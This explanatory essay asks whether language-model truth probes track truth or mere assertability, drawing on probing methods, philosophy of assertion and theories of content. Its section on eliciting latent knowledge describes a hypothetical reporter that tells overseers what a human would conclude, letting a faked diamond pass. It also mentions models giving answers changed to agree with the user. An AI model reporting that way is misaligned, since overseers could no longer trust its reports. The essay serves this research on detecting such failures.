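# Whether pretraining, human feedback or verifiable rewards make a language model's truth feature track truth or assertability

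## How language models are trained and how truth is read from their activations

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. While a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and since about 2022 researchers have found patterns in those numbers that differ between true and false statements. Such a pattern is called a truth feature, but the name is provisional, because the pattern could track either truth or something that usually goes along with it, such as what most texts say or what human judges like to read. Which of these it tracks may depend on how developers trained the model, because different kinds of training reward different things.

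### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "The capital of France is Paris." is about seven tokens. The model replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. All these vectors have the same length within a given model, hundreds of numbers in a small model and 8,192 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

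The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and a small network called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so at any depth the vector equals the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

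A model's activations are the numbers it computes for each input. Its weights are the strengths of the connections between the network's units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the training algorithm adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. After training, the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

Because layers pass information to each other by adding vectors to the residual stream, a piece of information can lie along a direction in the space of possible activations. Elhage and colleagues point out that different layers can use different directions without interfering, and that information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. The dot product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results, measures how far an activation lies along a direction. Most research on truth features consists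 of finding a good direction and computing this dot product.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The loss at that position, called the cross-entropy loss, is

loss = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it),

and training lowers its average over the whole collection. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the same objective with the sign reversed, as a log-likelihood to maximise. Suppose the passage reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 there (with natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. What raises the score in pretraining is a higher probability on the token that really came next in the text. The outcome is a base model, with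 a great deal of knowledge and little ability to use it on request.

After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning continues with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses. The model scores higher when it gives more probability to the words of the example response. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, human labellers wrote these responses.

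Preference training uses judgements of answers instead of example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human labellers compare answers, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the language model's weights to make answers with a high predicted rating more probable (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the weights directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods train the model to give answers more like the ones the labellers prefer. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of labellers among the limits of the InstructGPT work.

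The last kind of training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with a key, running the code against tests or passing the proof to a proof checker. An attempt scores higher if it passes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that this training can only strengthen attempts the model already makes occasionally.

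Developers do not always use all of these stages or follow this order. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, lists pretraining, two further phases of base training, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as a variant in which reinforcement learning starts from the base model. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers who train for reasoning and agent work often skip preference tuning. A difference between a "reasoning-trained" model and its base model could therefore come from any of several stages, and comparing the two requires knowing which stages the developers used.

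### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for "true". To build one, researchers collect statements with known truth values, run each through the model, and record the residual-stream vector at one layer and token. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran statements built from simple templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", through Meta's Llama 2 models. They recorded the vector at the full stop, where information about the whole sentence seemed to collect. Researchers usually choose a layer near the middle, where *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that probe accuracy peaks.

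This example uses two dimensions and invented numbers to show the arithmetic, though real activations have thousands of dimensions. Truth moves the activation 2 steps right, and a familiar country moves it 4 steps right and 4 steps up.

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | true | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| The capital of Bhutan is Thimphu | true | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
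| The capital of France is Rome | false | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| The capital of Bhutan is Lima | false | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The difference-of-means method, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. Here the averages are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the direction is (2, 0). Each statement's score is the dot product of its activation with that direction, and the boundary between "true" and "false" is halfway between the two groups' average scores, here 0. The method recovers exactly the direction in which truth moves the activation, but it still puts Thimphu and Rome on the wrong side because familiarity also moves activations to the right.

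Logistic regression works from the labels. It looks for a weight vector w and a constant b such that

p(true) = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

fits the labels as closely as possible, where h is the activation. On these four points it settles on the direction (1, −1), which cancels familiarity and sorts every statement correctly. But (1, −1) lies 45 degrees away from the direction in which truth moves the activation. Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness: when another feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts away from it, which is good for sorting and bad for finding out where the model encodes truth.

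On real data, the two methods often classify statements about equally well. Marks and Tegmark found them similarly accurate on new kinds of statement in their 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, though difference of means did worse in the smallest model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses logistic regression without the constant b, on activations shifted so that their average is zero. It uses 70% of the statements for fitting and 30% for testing.

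The choice of statements can matter more than the choice of method. Suppose the training set held only the Paris and Lima sentences. Both methods would then return the direction (3, 2), up to length, and would sort the training set perfectly. But that probe would misclassify the other two sentences, scoring Rome 7 and Thimphu −7, because it has mostly picked up familiarity. Marks and Tegmark found a real case of this problem. In the early layers of one model, true and false statements about cities separated in one direction, and their negations separated in the opposite direction. A feature for "these two names go together" would produce this pattern, since the names go together in true sentences with "is in" and in false sentences with "is not in". Probes trained on the statements together with their negations carried over better to other data.

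### AUROC

Papers usually report a probe's quality as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The table has four pairs of one true and one false statement. Difference of means ranks three of them correctly, failing only on Thimphu against Rome, so its AUROC is 0.75. Logistic regression ranks all four correctly and has an AUROC of 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the probe's decision boundary, so a probe with a high AUROC can still misclassify many statements if its boundary is in the wrong place.

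An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and a value well below that means the ranking is reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports values above 0.95 for probes tested on the kind of statement used to fit them, and about 0.55 for probes for ordinary truths tested on answers that a model had changed to agree with the user. One probe fell to 0.28 on ordinary statements. The researchers had fitted it to data in which the user expected falsehoods and true statements counted as lies, so a partly reversed ranking is not very surprising.

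### Reading a feature and changing it

Probing reads a model's activations without changing them. A high AUROC shows that the activations can be used to tell true statements from false ones, but not whether the model uses that difference in its later computation. The readout is the part of that computation that uses a feature to produce the model's words. To study it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output.

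Patching is one way to find which activations affect a model's answer. Marks and Tegmark gave a model a few labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and a second prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They stored the activations from the Toronto prompt, reran the Chicago prompt with one stored vector swapped in, and measured how far the output moved from FALSE towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and position. The swaps that mattered were at the city's name, the end of the statement (including its full stop), and the last token before the answer. The effect at the full stop is the reason for taking probe activations there.

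Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of swapping in a stored vector. In the toy example, adding the difference-of-means direction (2, 0) to the Rome activation (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the Paris activation. Adding the logistic direction, scaled to move the average false score to the average true score, gives (2, 1), which corresponds to no statement. Difference of means should therefore steer better, and in Marks and Tegmark's experiments it mostly did. They took directions from city statements and their negations in the 13-billion-parameter model and applied them to statements about Spanish vocabulary. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones, or the reverse. Difference of means reached 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false, compared with 0.33 and 0.52 for logistic regression.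 *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduced the difference-of-means result, with scores of 0.88 and 0.98.

However, a direction that separates true statements from false ones does not necessarily steer a model toward right answers. Ying and colleagues isolated a direction that separated true from false across all their domains, but adding it to the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model slightly lowered the probability of right answers relative to wrong ones. Most directions specific to one domain raised that relative probability, also slightly.

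Successful steering does not show what a feature means, either. Marks and Tegmark built another direction from passages with no factual claims to judge. Half the passages ended in the most likely next token and half in the hundredth most likely. This direction classified truth poorly, doing worse than chance on some sets, yet in the 13-billion-parameter model it moved the TRUE and FALSE answers by 0.70 and 0.54 on the same scale. They suggest this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish vocabulary set, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

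### One example, several explanations

Suppose a truth feature has a high value for "The capital of France is Paris" and a low one for "The capital of France is Rome". The feature could have these values because it tracks truth, textual endorsement or rater approval. The training texts state almost without exception that the capital is Paris, and a human rater would approve of that answer and mark down the other, as would an automatic checker with an answer key. Testing more capitals would not distinguish between these explanations, because truth, textual endorsement and rater approval agree on all of them.

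Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and acknowledge that these cannot separate truth from what is widely believed or what educated people believe. But they can rule out that the feature only measures how probable a sentence is as text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter model gives "France" the highest probability of any country, and truth and probability correlate at −0.63 across their negated city statements. Probes fitted to statements and their negations still correctly classify such sentences as true or false.

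That result is narrower than it may seem, because a feature for textual endorsement would also have a high value on "Paris is not in Japan". Few texts contain that sentence, but what they say about Paris implies it. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on artificial data in which "true" meant only the pairing that occurred most often, and a linear separation between true and false still appeared.

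Telling the explanations apart requires statements on which they differ, such as a falsehood that most texts repeat. Even then, a high value of the feature for that falsehood is ambiguous. The feature may represent truth but be wrong about this statement, or it may correctly represent what texts say, and the activation is the same in both cases.

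## Truth, assertability, approval and passing a check

A language model's truth feature may have a high value on a common falsehood. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the feature represents. It could represent that a statement is true, that the training texts present it as true, that raters approve of it, or that it passes an automatic check. The last three are kinds of assertability. A statement is assertable when some community's standards allow people to assert it, whether or not it is true. Philosophers worked out how assertability differs from truth long before language models existed.

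### Truth and warrant

Truth follows a rule that philosophers call the equivalence schema: it is true that P if and only if P. For example, it is true that grass is green if and only if grass is green. The rule includes no reference to anyone's evidence.

In the 1960s and 1970s the British philosopher Michael Dummett proposed explaining the meaning of a sentence by the conditions that would justify someone in asserting it, rather than those that would make it true. Wright (2012), in *Meaning and Assertibility*, stresses that only evidence counts towards this kind of justification, which philosophers call warrant. A remark can be rude or irrelevant and still be assertible in Dummett's sense.

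Hale and Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, point out that a person can have full warrant for asserting something false, or assert something true without any warrant. In an example from the philosopher Paolo Casalegno, which Wright discusses, John sees puddles in the street and says that it has been raining. Someone he trusts then tells him that it did not rain and that street cleaners left the puddles. John takes his statement back, but he had warrant for it when he made it.

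Wright (1998), in *Truth*, also derives the difference from the equivalence schema. Putting "not-P" in place of P gives

it is true that not-P ↔ not-P,

and negating both sides of the original gives

it is not true that P ↔ not-P.

Together these imply that P fails to be true exactly when its negation is true. Warrant does not follow this pattern, because if no evidence bears on P either way, neither P nor its negation is warranted.

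The difference also shows up when a statement becomes part of a longer one. The same evidence warrants "I will live to ninety" and "I foresee that I will live to ninety". But Wright observes that their negations differ, because someone can live to ninety without foreseeing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dummett himself thought that in some contexts, particularly conditionals about the future, speakers need a concept of truth separate from correct assertion.

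Wright tried to use warrant to define a property closer to truth. A statement is superassertible if someone investigating it could obtain a warrant for it that would survive any further relevant information. John's statement about the rain is not superassertible, because the news about the street cleaners removes its warrant. Wright argues that truth may consist in superassertibility in some areas of thought, but he excludes areas where a statement can be true with no evidence available for it. *Anti-realist Semantics* (1982) gives the example of James II's weight on his twenty-eighth birthday, which nobody can now observe. Edwards (1996), in *Anti-realist truth and concepts of superassertibility*, objects that many test procedures can give wrong results even under ideal conditions, and that Wright's definition ignores this.

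### Three stand-ins for assertability

Dummett's proposal has a weakness that also matters for language models. Wright notes that asserting something is an action, and that evidence justifies an action only relative to a goal. The same evidence can justify a sincere report, a lie or a joke, depending on what the speaker wants. To define assertability by evidence alone, one has to assume that the speaker aims to tell the truth, so the definition already relies on the notion of truth. Training objectives do not set truth-telling as the goal. People write texts to inform, entertain or sell, raters may reward tact, and a checker only runs its code. Texts, raters and checkers therefore set three different standards, each of which needs its own definition.

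A statement has textual endorsement, relative to a collection of training texts, if more of the collection asserts or implies it than asserts or implies its negation. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* describes how developers filter training texts by removing repeated paragraphs, texts with blacklisted words and low-quality passages, judging quality by similarity to trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Removing repeated paragraphs could change whether a statement has textual endorsement without changing whether it is true.

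A statement has rater approval, relative to a question and a group of raters, if they would prefer an answer that asserts it to a similar answer that denies it or leaves the matter open. A reward model trained on the raters' choices can take their place. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the usual loss for such a model, which for one pair of answers is

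loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where r is the predicted rating and σ is the same function as in logistic regression. A gap of 2 between the ratings gives a loss of 0.13, and a gap of 0 gives 0.69. Nothing else enters the formula. If both answers are false, training still raises the rating of the one that the raters preferred.

An answer has checker acceptance, relative to a given program, if that program returns "pass". Many statements are not in a form that any checker can take. Whether an answer passes can also depend as much on the details of the code as on the answer. For example, a program that compares strings may accept "1/2" and reject "0.5".

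Like warrant, all three fail Wright's test with negation. Texts can contain neither P nor not-P, raters can prefer "nobody knows" to either, and a proof checker can reject attempted proofs of both a theorem and its negation. They also fall short of superassertibility, because the result depends on a fixed collection of texts, one round of judgements or one run of a program, and later evidence can't change it unless developers collect new data.

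Some philosophers think a language model represents only a standard of this kind. Ruyant argues that such a model represents a class of "appropriate" linguistic productions that its makers construct, and does not directly represent the world. His argument is about what the whole model represents for its users, as a map represents a city. It leaves open whether some pattern inside the model represents how things are, which might help it produce appropriate text. Arai and Tsugawa hold that truth in these models is relative to the training data, and propose a consensus theory that draws on human feedback. But the consensus in the texts can conflict with the consensus among the raters, so the theory needs a rule for which one determines truth. It also makes it hard to describe a falsehood that everyone repeats as a mistake.

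### Six statements on which the standards may differ

This table applies the four definitions to one ordinary statement and five harder ones.

| Statement | Truth | Textual endorsement | Rater approval | Checker acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is Paris" | yes | yes | yes | yes, with a correct answer key |
| "Napoleon was unusually short" (a popular misconception) | no | yes, if passing mentions outnumber corrections | yes, unless the raters look it up | depends on the answer key |
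| "James II weighed over 70 kilograms on his twenty-eighth birthday" (assuming nobody recorded it) | either yes or no | neither for nor against | no, careful raters prefer "nobody knows" | no answer key exists |
| "You interrupted your colleague six times" (an unwelcome fact, from a transcript the user supplied) | yes | neither for nor against | no, if the raters want to please the user | no check exists |
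| "This program sorts any list" (a correct program with a faulty test) | yes | neither for nor against, because the program is new | yes, if the raters can follow the code | no |
| "This equation has no whole-number solutions" (true, but nobody has proved it) | yes | neither for nor against | no, careful raters prefer "unproved" | no, there is no proof to submit |

The Napoleon statement separates truth from textual endorsement, but it doesn't separate textual endorsement from rater approval well, because raters have read many of the training texts. The meeting transcript does this better. There, a feature for what the training texts say can draw only on the transcript itself, while a feature for rater approval should have a low value.

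If nobody could ever find a proof, the equation also separates truth from superassertibility. A realist would say the statement is true anyway, while someone who identifies mathematical truth with superassertibility would deny that it is true.

But experiments can't use James II's weight or the equation, because nobody can supply the right label. Also, a model without evidence would probably give both a middling value, whatever its feature represents. Experimenters need cases where they have better evidence than the texts, the raters or the checker. They can look up Napoleon's height, count interruptions in the transcript and prove that the program is correct.

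### Direct translation and human simulation

Even careful experimenters label statements on the basis of evidence. Wright (1996) points out that a reason to think a sentence true is also a warrant for accepting it, and vice versa. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and one is asked to mark the statements that are true while the other is asked to mark those that the evidence justifies accepting. They will produce the same list, so we can't tell from the labels which instruction a labeller followed.

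*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, applies this to a system that learns from human labels. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans keep the diamond safe. Under others, a thief replaces it with a convincing fake, so the camera shows the same picture. To predict the footage accurately, the predictor has to represent the swap somewhere in its computation. The report therefore adds a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

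Christiano and colleagues train the reporter on simple cases, which people can label because they can tell what happened. At least two very different reporters would fit those labels. They describe these reporters by supposing that the predictor and the human labeller each reason with a Bayes net, a network whose arrows show which variables depend on which others.

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's. If the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is.
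- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, and computes what a person would conclude from them.

If the thief leaves a fake that no person could detect, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". On the simple cases they give the same answers, so they have the same loss and the data don't favour either one. Mistakes in the labels favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. If people label 1,000 cases and a fake fools them in 10, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 990.

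Better labels may not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider asking the person who planned the tampering to label the result, since the planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss. That would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could instead simulate someone who checks for every trick that humans can think of, and it would fail only on tricks beyond human understanding. A follow-up, the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, considers rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. A simulator could pass that test too, by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible.

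These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, and they say it is not obvious whether training would find a direct translator or a human simulator. So agreement with human labels is weak evidence of direct translation, but we can't estimate from this argument how often simulation would occur.

### The same problem for truth probes

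A truth probe is a very simple reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) makes this connection explicit and uses probes to look for activation patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is false. People choose the labels for the probe's training statements, or take them from databases that other people compiled.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Let the first number in an activation be 1 if the model represents a statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let the second be 1 if the model represents the labeller as accepting the statement and −1 otherwise. On ordinary statements the two numbers agree, so every true statement has the activation (1, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate the true statements from the false ones perfectly, with equal loss. Difference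 of means gives (2, 2), a mixture of the two.

A misconception that the model represents as false but the labeller accepts has the activation (−1, 1). Its score along (2, 2) is 0, which puts it on the boundary. If the training data include such statements and the labeller marks them true, logistic regression, run for long enough, approaches the direction (0, 1), which ignores truth. If a better-informed labeller marks them false, it approaches (1, 0). A few correctly labelled misconceptions can therefore separate truth from what the first labeller accepts, which no number of ordinary statements can do. But a labeller can knowingly correct only the misconceptions they are aware of, so the probe might still track what a careful person with good reference books would accept.

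Linear probes have one advantage over the reporters in the 2021 report, which is that they are too simple to compute what a person would believe on their own. A linear probe can behave like a human simulator only if the model already computes something similar. A model trained to predict human writing may well do this, since people's beliefs affect what they write, but researchers can look for that computation separately.

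### Correlation and error

How well a feature correlates with truth depends on which statements researchers test. Suppose a feature equals 1 when the training texts endorse a statement and 0 otherwise. If the test set has 50 true statements and 50 false ones, and the texts endorse all the true statements and 5 of the false ones, the feature's AUROC is 0.95, counting ties as half. If researchers replace the other 45 false statements with misconceptions that the texts also endorse, the AUROC falls to 0.5, even though the model has not changed.

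Whether the feature is mistaken about the misconceptions is a separate question that depends on its content. If its content is textual endorsement, it is right about every statement in both sets. Similarly, when burnt toast sets off a smoke alarm, the alarm is mistaken if its content is "there is a fire" but correct if its content is "there is smoke". The fact that it went off doesn't show which content it has.

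A feature that correlates highly with truth may therefore represent something else, and one that correlates weakly may still represent truth, because a model with poor evidence could often be wrong about what is true. Theories of content are attempts to settle what a feature represents using further facts, such as what it carries information about or which of its effects explains why training kept it.

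## What a feature carries information about

The rings in a tree stump carry information about the tree's age because older trees have more rings. Informational theories of content try to explain representation in terms of such relationships. On these theories, what a truth feature represents depends on how its activity varies with truth, textual endorsement and other properties of statements. Its activity will vary with several of these at once, so a theory has to specify which one the feature represents while still allowing the feature to misrepresent it sometimes.

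### Perfect indicators and the disjunction problem

The American philosopher Fred Dretske gave one of the first such accounts in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). As Artiga and Sebastián (2020), in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, summarise it, a state R carries the information that S holds if, given certain background conditions,

P(S | R) = 1, and P(S) < 1 without R.

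R is then a perfect indicator of S, so it can never be wrong. Dretske addressed this by distinguishing a learning period from the time after it. During learning, R occurs only when S holds, and so acquires its content. Later, R can occur without S, and is then mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports two objections by Jerry Fodor. The first is that learning has no clear end. In the second, someone learns to produce a mental state R on seeing dogs and, just after the lessons end, produces R on seeing a fox. The fox would have had the same effect a day earlier, during the lessons, so R could just as well mean "dog or fox". The first objection largely doesn't apply to language models, because their weights stop changing when training ends. But the second applies with more force, because pretraining texts repeat many common falsehoods, and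 a truth feature may well have fired on some of them during the learning period.

Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If dogs and distant foxes both produce R, then R could mean "dog" and be wrong about foxes, or mean "dog or fox" and be right every time. In the same way, a truth feature could mean "true" and make errors, or mean "true or widely repeated" and make none.

Fodor's own solution, asymmetric dependence, is that R means "dog" because the causal law linking foxes to R depends on the law linking dogs to R, but not the reverse. Foxes produce R only because people mistake them for dogs. If dogs stopped producing R, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still produce R if foxes stopped.

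For a feature learned from text, this test seems to favour endorsement. If everyone who wrote the training texts had been wrong about the world's capitals, the feature would still fire on endorsed statements about capitals but no longer on true ones. If it stopped firing on endorsed statements, it would also stop firing on true ones, since the facts reach it only through texts. The Stanford entry describes a similar result for vision. If dogs produce R only through one pattern of light on the retina, R means the pattern rather than the dog. If they produce R through many patterns, of sound as well as light, there is no single law that all the others depend on, so R has no content. A truth feature that draws on encyclopedias, sums and eyewitness reports might have no content for the same reason.

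### Choosing the content that shares the most information

Later accounts drop the requirement of perfect correlation and compare candidates for what a state represents. Artiga and Sebastián discuss Chris Eliasmith's version, on which a neural state represents the events that are causally related to it and have the highest statistical dependence with it. Marius Usher's *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001) measures the dependence by mutual information. On Usher's account, a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, even when something else caused it this time, so a "dog" state caused by a fox can be an error.

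Mutual information is the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If F is whether a feature fires and X is whether a statement has some property, then

I(F; X) = H(X) − H(X | F),

where H is uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p,

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit, and a property that 90% of statements have has an uncertainty of 0.47 bits.

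Suppose that of 1,000 statements, 850 are true and endorsed by the texts, 50 are true and unendorsed, 70 are false and endorsed, and 30 are false and unendorsed. When a feature fires on exactly the 920 endorsed statements, 92% of its firings (850 of 920) are on true statements. Since 90% of all the statements are true, a firing barely raises the probability that a statement is true. When the feature does not fire, 50 of the 80 statements are true.

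Once we know whether the feature fired, the remaining uncertainty about truth is 0.92 × 0.388 + 0.08 × 0.954 = 0.434 bits. It was 0.469 bits before, so the feature shares only about 0.04 bits of information with truth. Knowing whether it fired also removes all 0.40 bits of uncertainty about whether the texts endorse a statement, so the feature shares 0.40 bits with endorsement. The same calculation works for mixed contents.

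| Candidate content | Statements that have it | Chance that a firing is on such a statement | Chance that such a statement makes the feature fire | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| endorsed | 920 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 bits |
| true and endorsed | 850 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.25 bits |
| true or endorsed | 970 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.12 bits |
| true | 900 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.04 bits |

Each column of chances, taken alone, leaves endorsement tied with a mixed content. Mutual information depends on both directions and breaks the tie, so it also solves the disjunction problem in this case.

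Usher's account has a second condition, which compares states instead of contents. A state represents S only if no other state raises the probability of S as much. Artiga and Sebastián object that brains often represent the same thing twice, for example when vision and hearing both track a moving object. The same objection applies to transformers, where a feature in one layer's residual stream often has a near-copy in the next layer's, and at most one of the two could represent S.

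### From the world to the texts to the feature

In the example we simply assumed that the feature follows endorsement. A more general argument starts from the way a text-trained model gets its information. Facts influence what people write, the texts shape the model's weights, and the weights together with a prompt, which is also text, produce the activation. Call the facts W, the texts X and the feature F. The chain is

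W → X → F.

If the facts affect the feature only through the texts, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(W; F) ≤ I(W; X) and I(W; F) ≤ I(X; F).

To see why, we can split the information that F shares with W and X together in two ways:

I(F; X) + I(F; W | X) = I(F; W) + I(F; X | W).

The second term on the left is zero because, given the texts, the facts provide no further information about the feature. The last term on the right can't be negative. So I(F; W) is at most I(F; X), and exchanging the roles of W and F gives the other inequality. A text-trained feature therefore cannot carry more information about the world than its texts do. For example, training on text cannot recover James II's weight if nobody recorded it.

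However, the limit depends on everything in the texts, which includes much more than which claims most of them endorse. In the example, endorsement shares 0.04 bits with truth, but the texts as a whole could provide all 0.47 bits needed to determine it. Most passages that mention Napoleon's height may call him short, while a few give his measured height and the length of the old French inch, and a model could work out the right answer from those few. So a feature learned from text can be a much better guide to truth than textual endorsement is.

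The inequality also limits only an average over the ways the facts and texts could have turned out. On a particular list of statements, a feature could by luck match the truth better than the texts justify. When raters look things up or a checker runs code, their feedback also carries information about the world into the weights, so the limit depends on the texts and feedback together.

### Near and distant causes

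By the inequality, a text-trained feature carries at least as much information about the texts as about the world. If a state represents whatever it shares the most information with, the texts are at least as good a candidate as the world for what the feature represents. But this best-information rule gives bad results for people, so the inequality alone doesn't show that the feature represents text.

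Artiga and Sebastián give the example of the fusiform face area, a part of the brain that responds to faces. Faces affect it through earlier stages of vision, so its activity will normally correlate better with neurons in those stages than with faces, and by the best-information rule it represents those neurons. In a transformer, the vectors one layer down completely determine a feature's value, so by the same rule the feature would represent those vectors instead of the texts. Eliasmith excludes causes inside the computation, which would rule out the vectors. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this still leaves near causes outside the computation, such as light or face-like shapes. For a language model, the texts are near causes of this kind.

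This is called the distality problem, and it is hard to solve together with the disjunction problem. Roche and Sober's *Disjunction and Distality* tests eight theories that use only causal order and probabilities, along with 240 combinations of them. It considers a chain in which each cause screens off the earlier ones, so once we know the nearer cause, the more distant one doesn't change the probability of the state. Some of the theories solve the disjunction problem and some solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

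People also learn some things indirectly, through testimony. Someone who has only read about Bhutan can still believe that its capital is Thimphu, and that belief is about a city rather than an atlas. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make a similar reply on behalf of language models, that cats cause texts about cats and these texts cause the activations. They add that a state can carry information about something that did not cause it. For example, a drop in air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, and the reading represents the storm.

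This reply shows that a feature mediated by text need not represent text, but not that the feature represents the world. The comparison with people is also inexact. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, notes that people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, fictional or long past. What reaches the retina is tied much more closely to what is in front of the eyes. A person reading an atlas can also check it by travelling, or at least knows from experience what a city is.

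Goldstein and Levinstein mention more direct evidence from an experiment by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. They found that the activations encoded the probability of each hidden state, given the sequence so far. The networks had therefore computed something about a distant cause they never observed. But those probabilities are a function of the observed sequence, so the activations also carry full information about a property of that sequence.

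Some philosophers look for a further condition to select the distant cause. According to *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Peter Schulte (2018) requires a constancy mechanism, such as the one that lets us see an object as the same size while its image on the retina grows and shrinks. The paper objects that Schulte only narrows an earlier proposal by Dretske and gives no argument for the restriction. Language models have something similar to a constancy mechanism. Goldstein and Levinstein report work on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same features were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese. A truth feature that stayed constant across languages and paraphrases would be unlikely to represent particular strings of words. It could still represent endorsement, though, because the texts can endorse a claim in any wording.

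### Structural correspondence

Another family of theories explains representation by a match between the relations among a system's states and the relations among things outside it. A map represents a city partly because places that are close together on the paper are close together on the ground. Gurnee and Tegmark found a direction in the activations of Llama 2 models along which historical events lie roughly in order of date. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that activations for colour words in older models resemble one another in some of the same ways as the colours themselves. Such a match can exist without any individual event or colour causing anything in the model, so structural correspondence seems to avoid the problem of mediation.

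Williams argues that a match alone is not enough, because structures match too many things. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. One match can also be a by-product of another. The ways people use "turquoise" and "navy" reflect how the colours look, so a model that captured only the statistics of these words would match the colours too.

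Williams holds that a match determines content only if the system exploits it. This means that later computation responds to the internal relations, and that the system succeeds at its task because those relations match the outside structure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) provide some evidence on the first condition. They took the vector that a model adds to get from "Poland" to "Warsaw" and added it to activations from other prompts. It turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases. On the second condition, Chen and colleagues (2023) pushed activations for cities away from the values that fitted the cities' real latitude and longitude, and the models became worse at naming each city's country.

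Chen and colleagues did not compare this with pushing the activations away from the statistics of place names, so Williams does not think their experiment settles which structure the models use. He suggests an experiment on cases where the two structures differ. Texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could move a model's activations towards the true country-capital pairs, or towards the most common pairs, and see which change improves its performance more.

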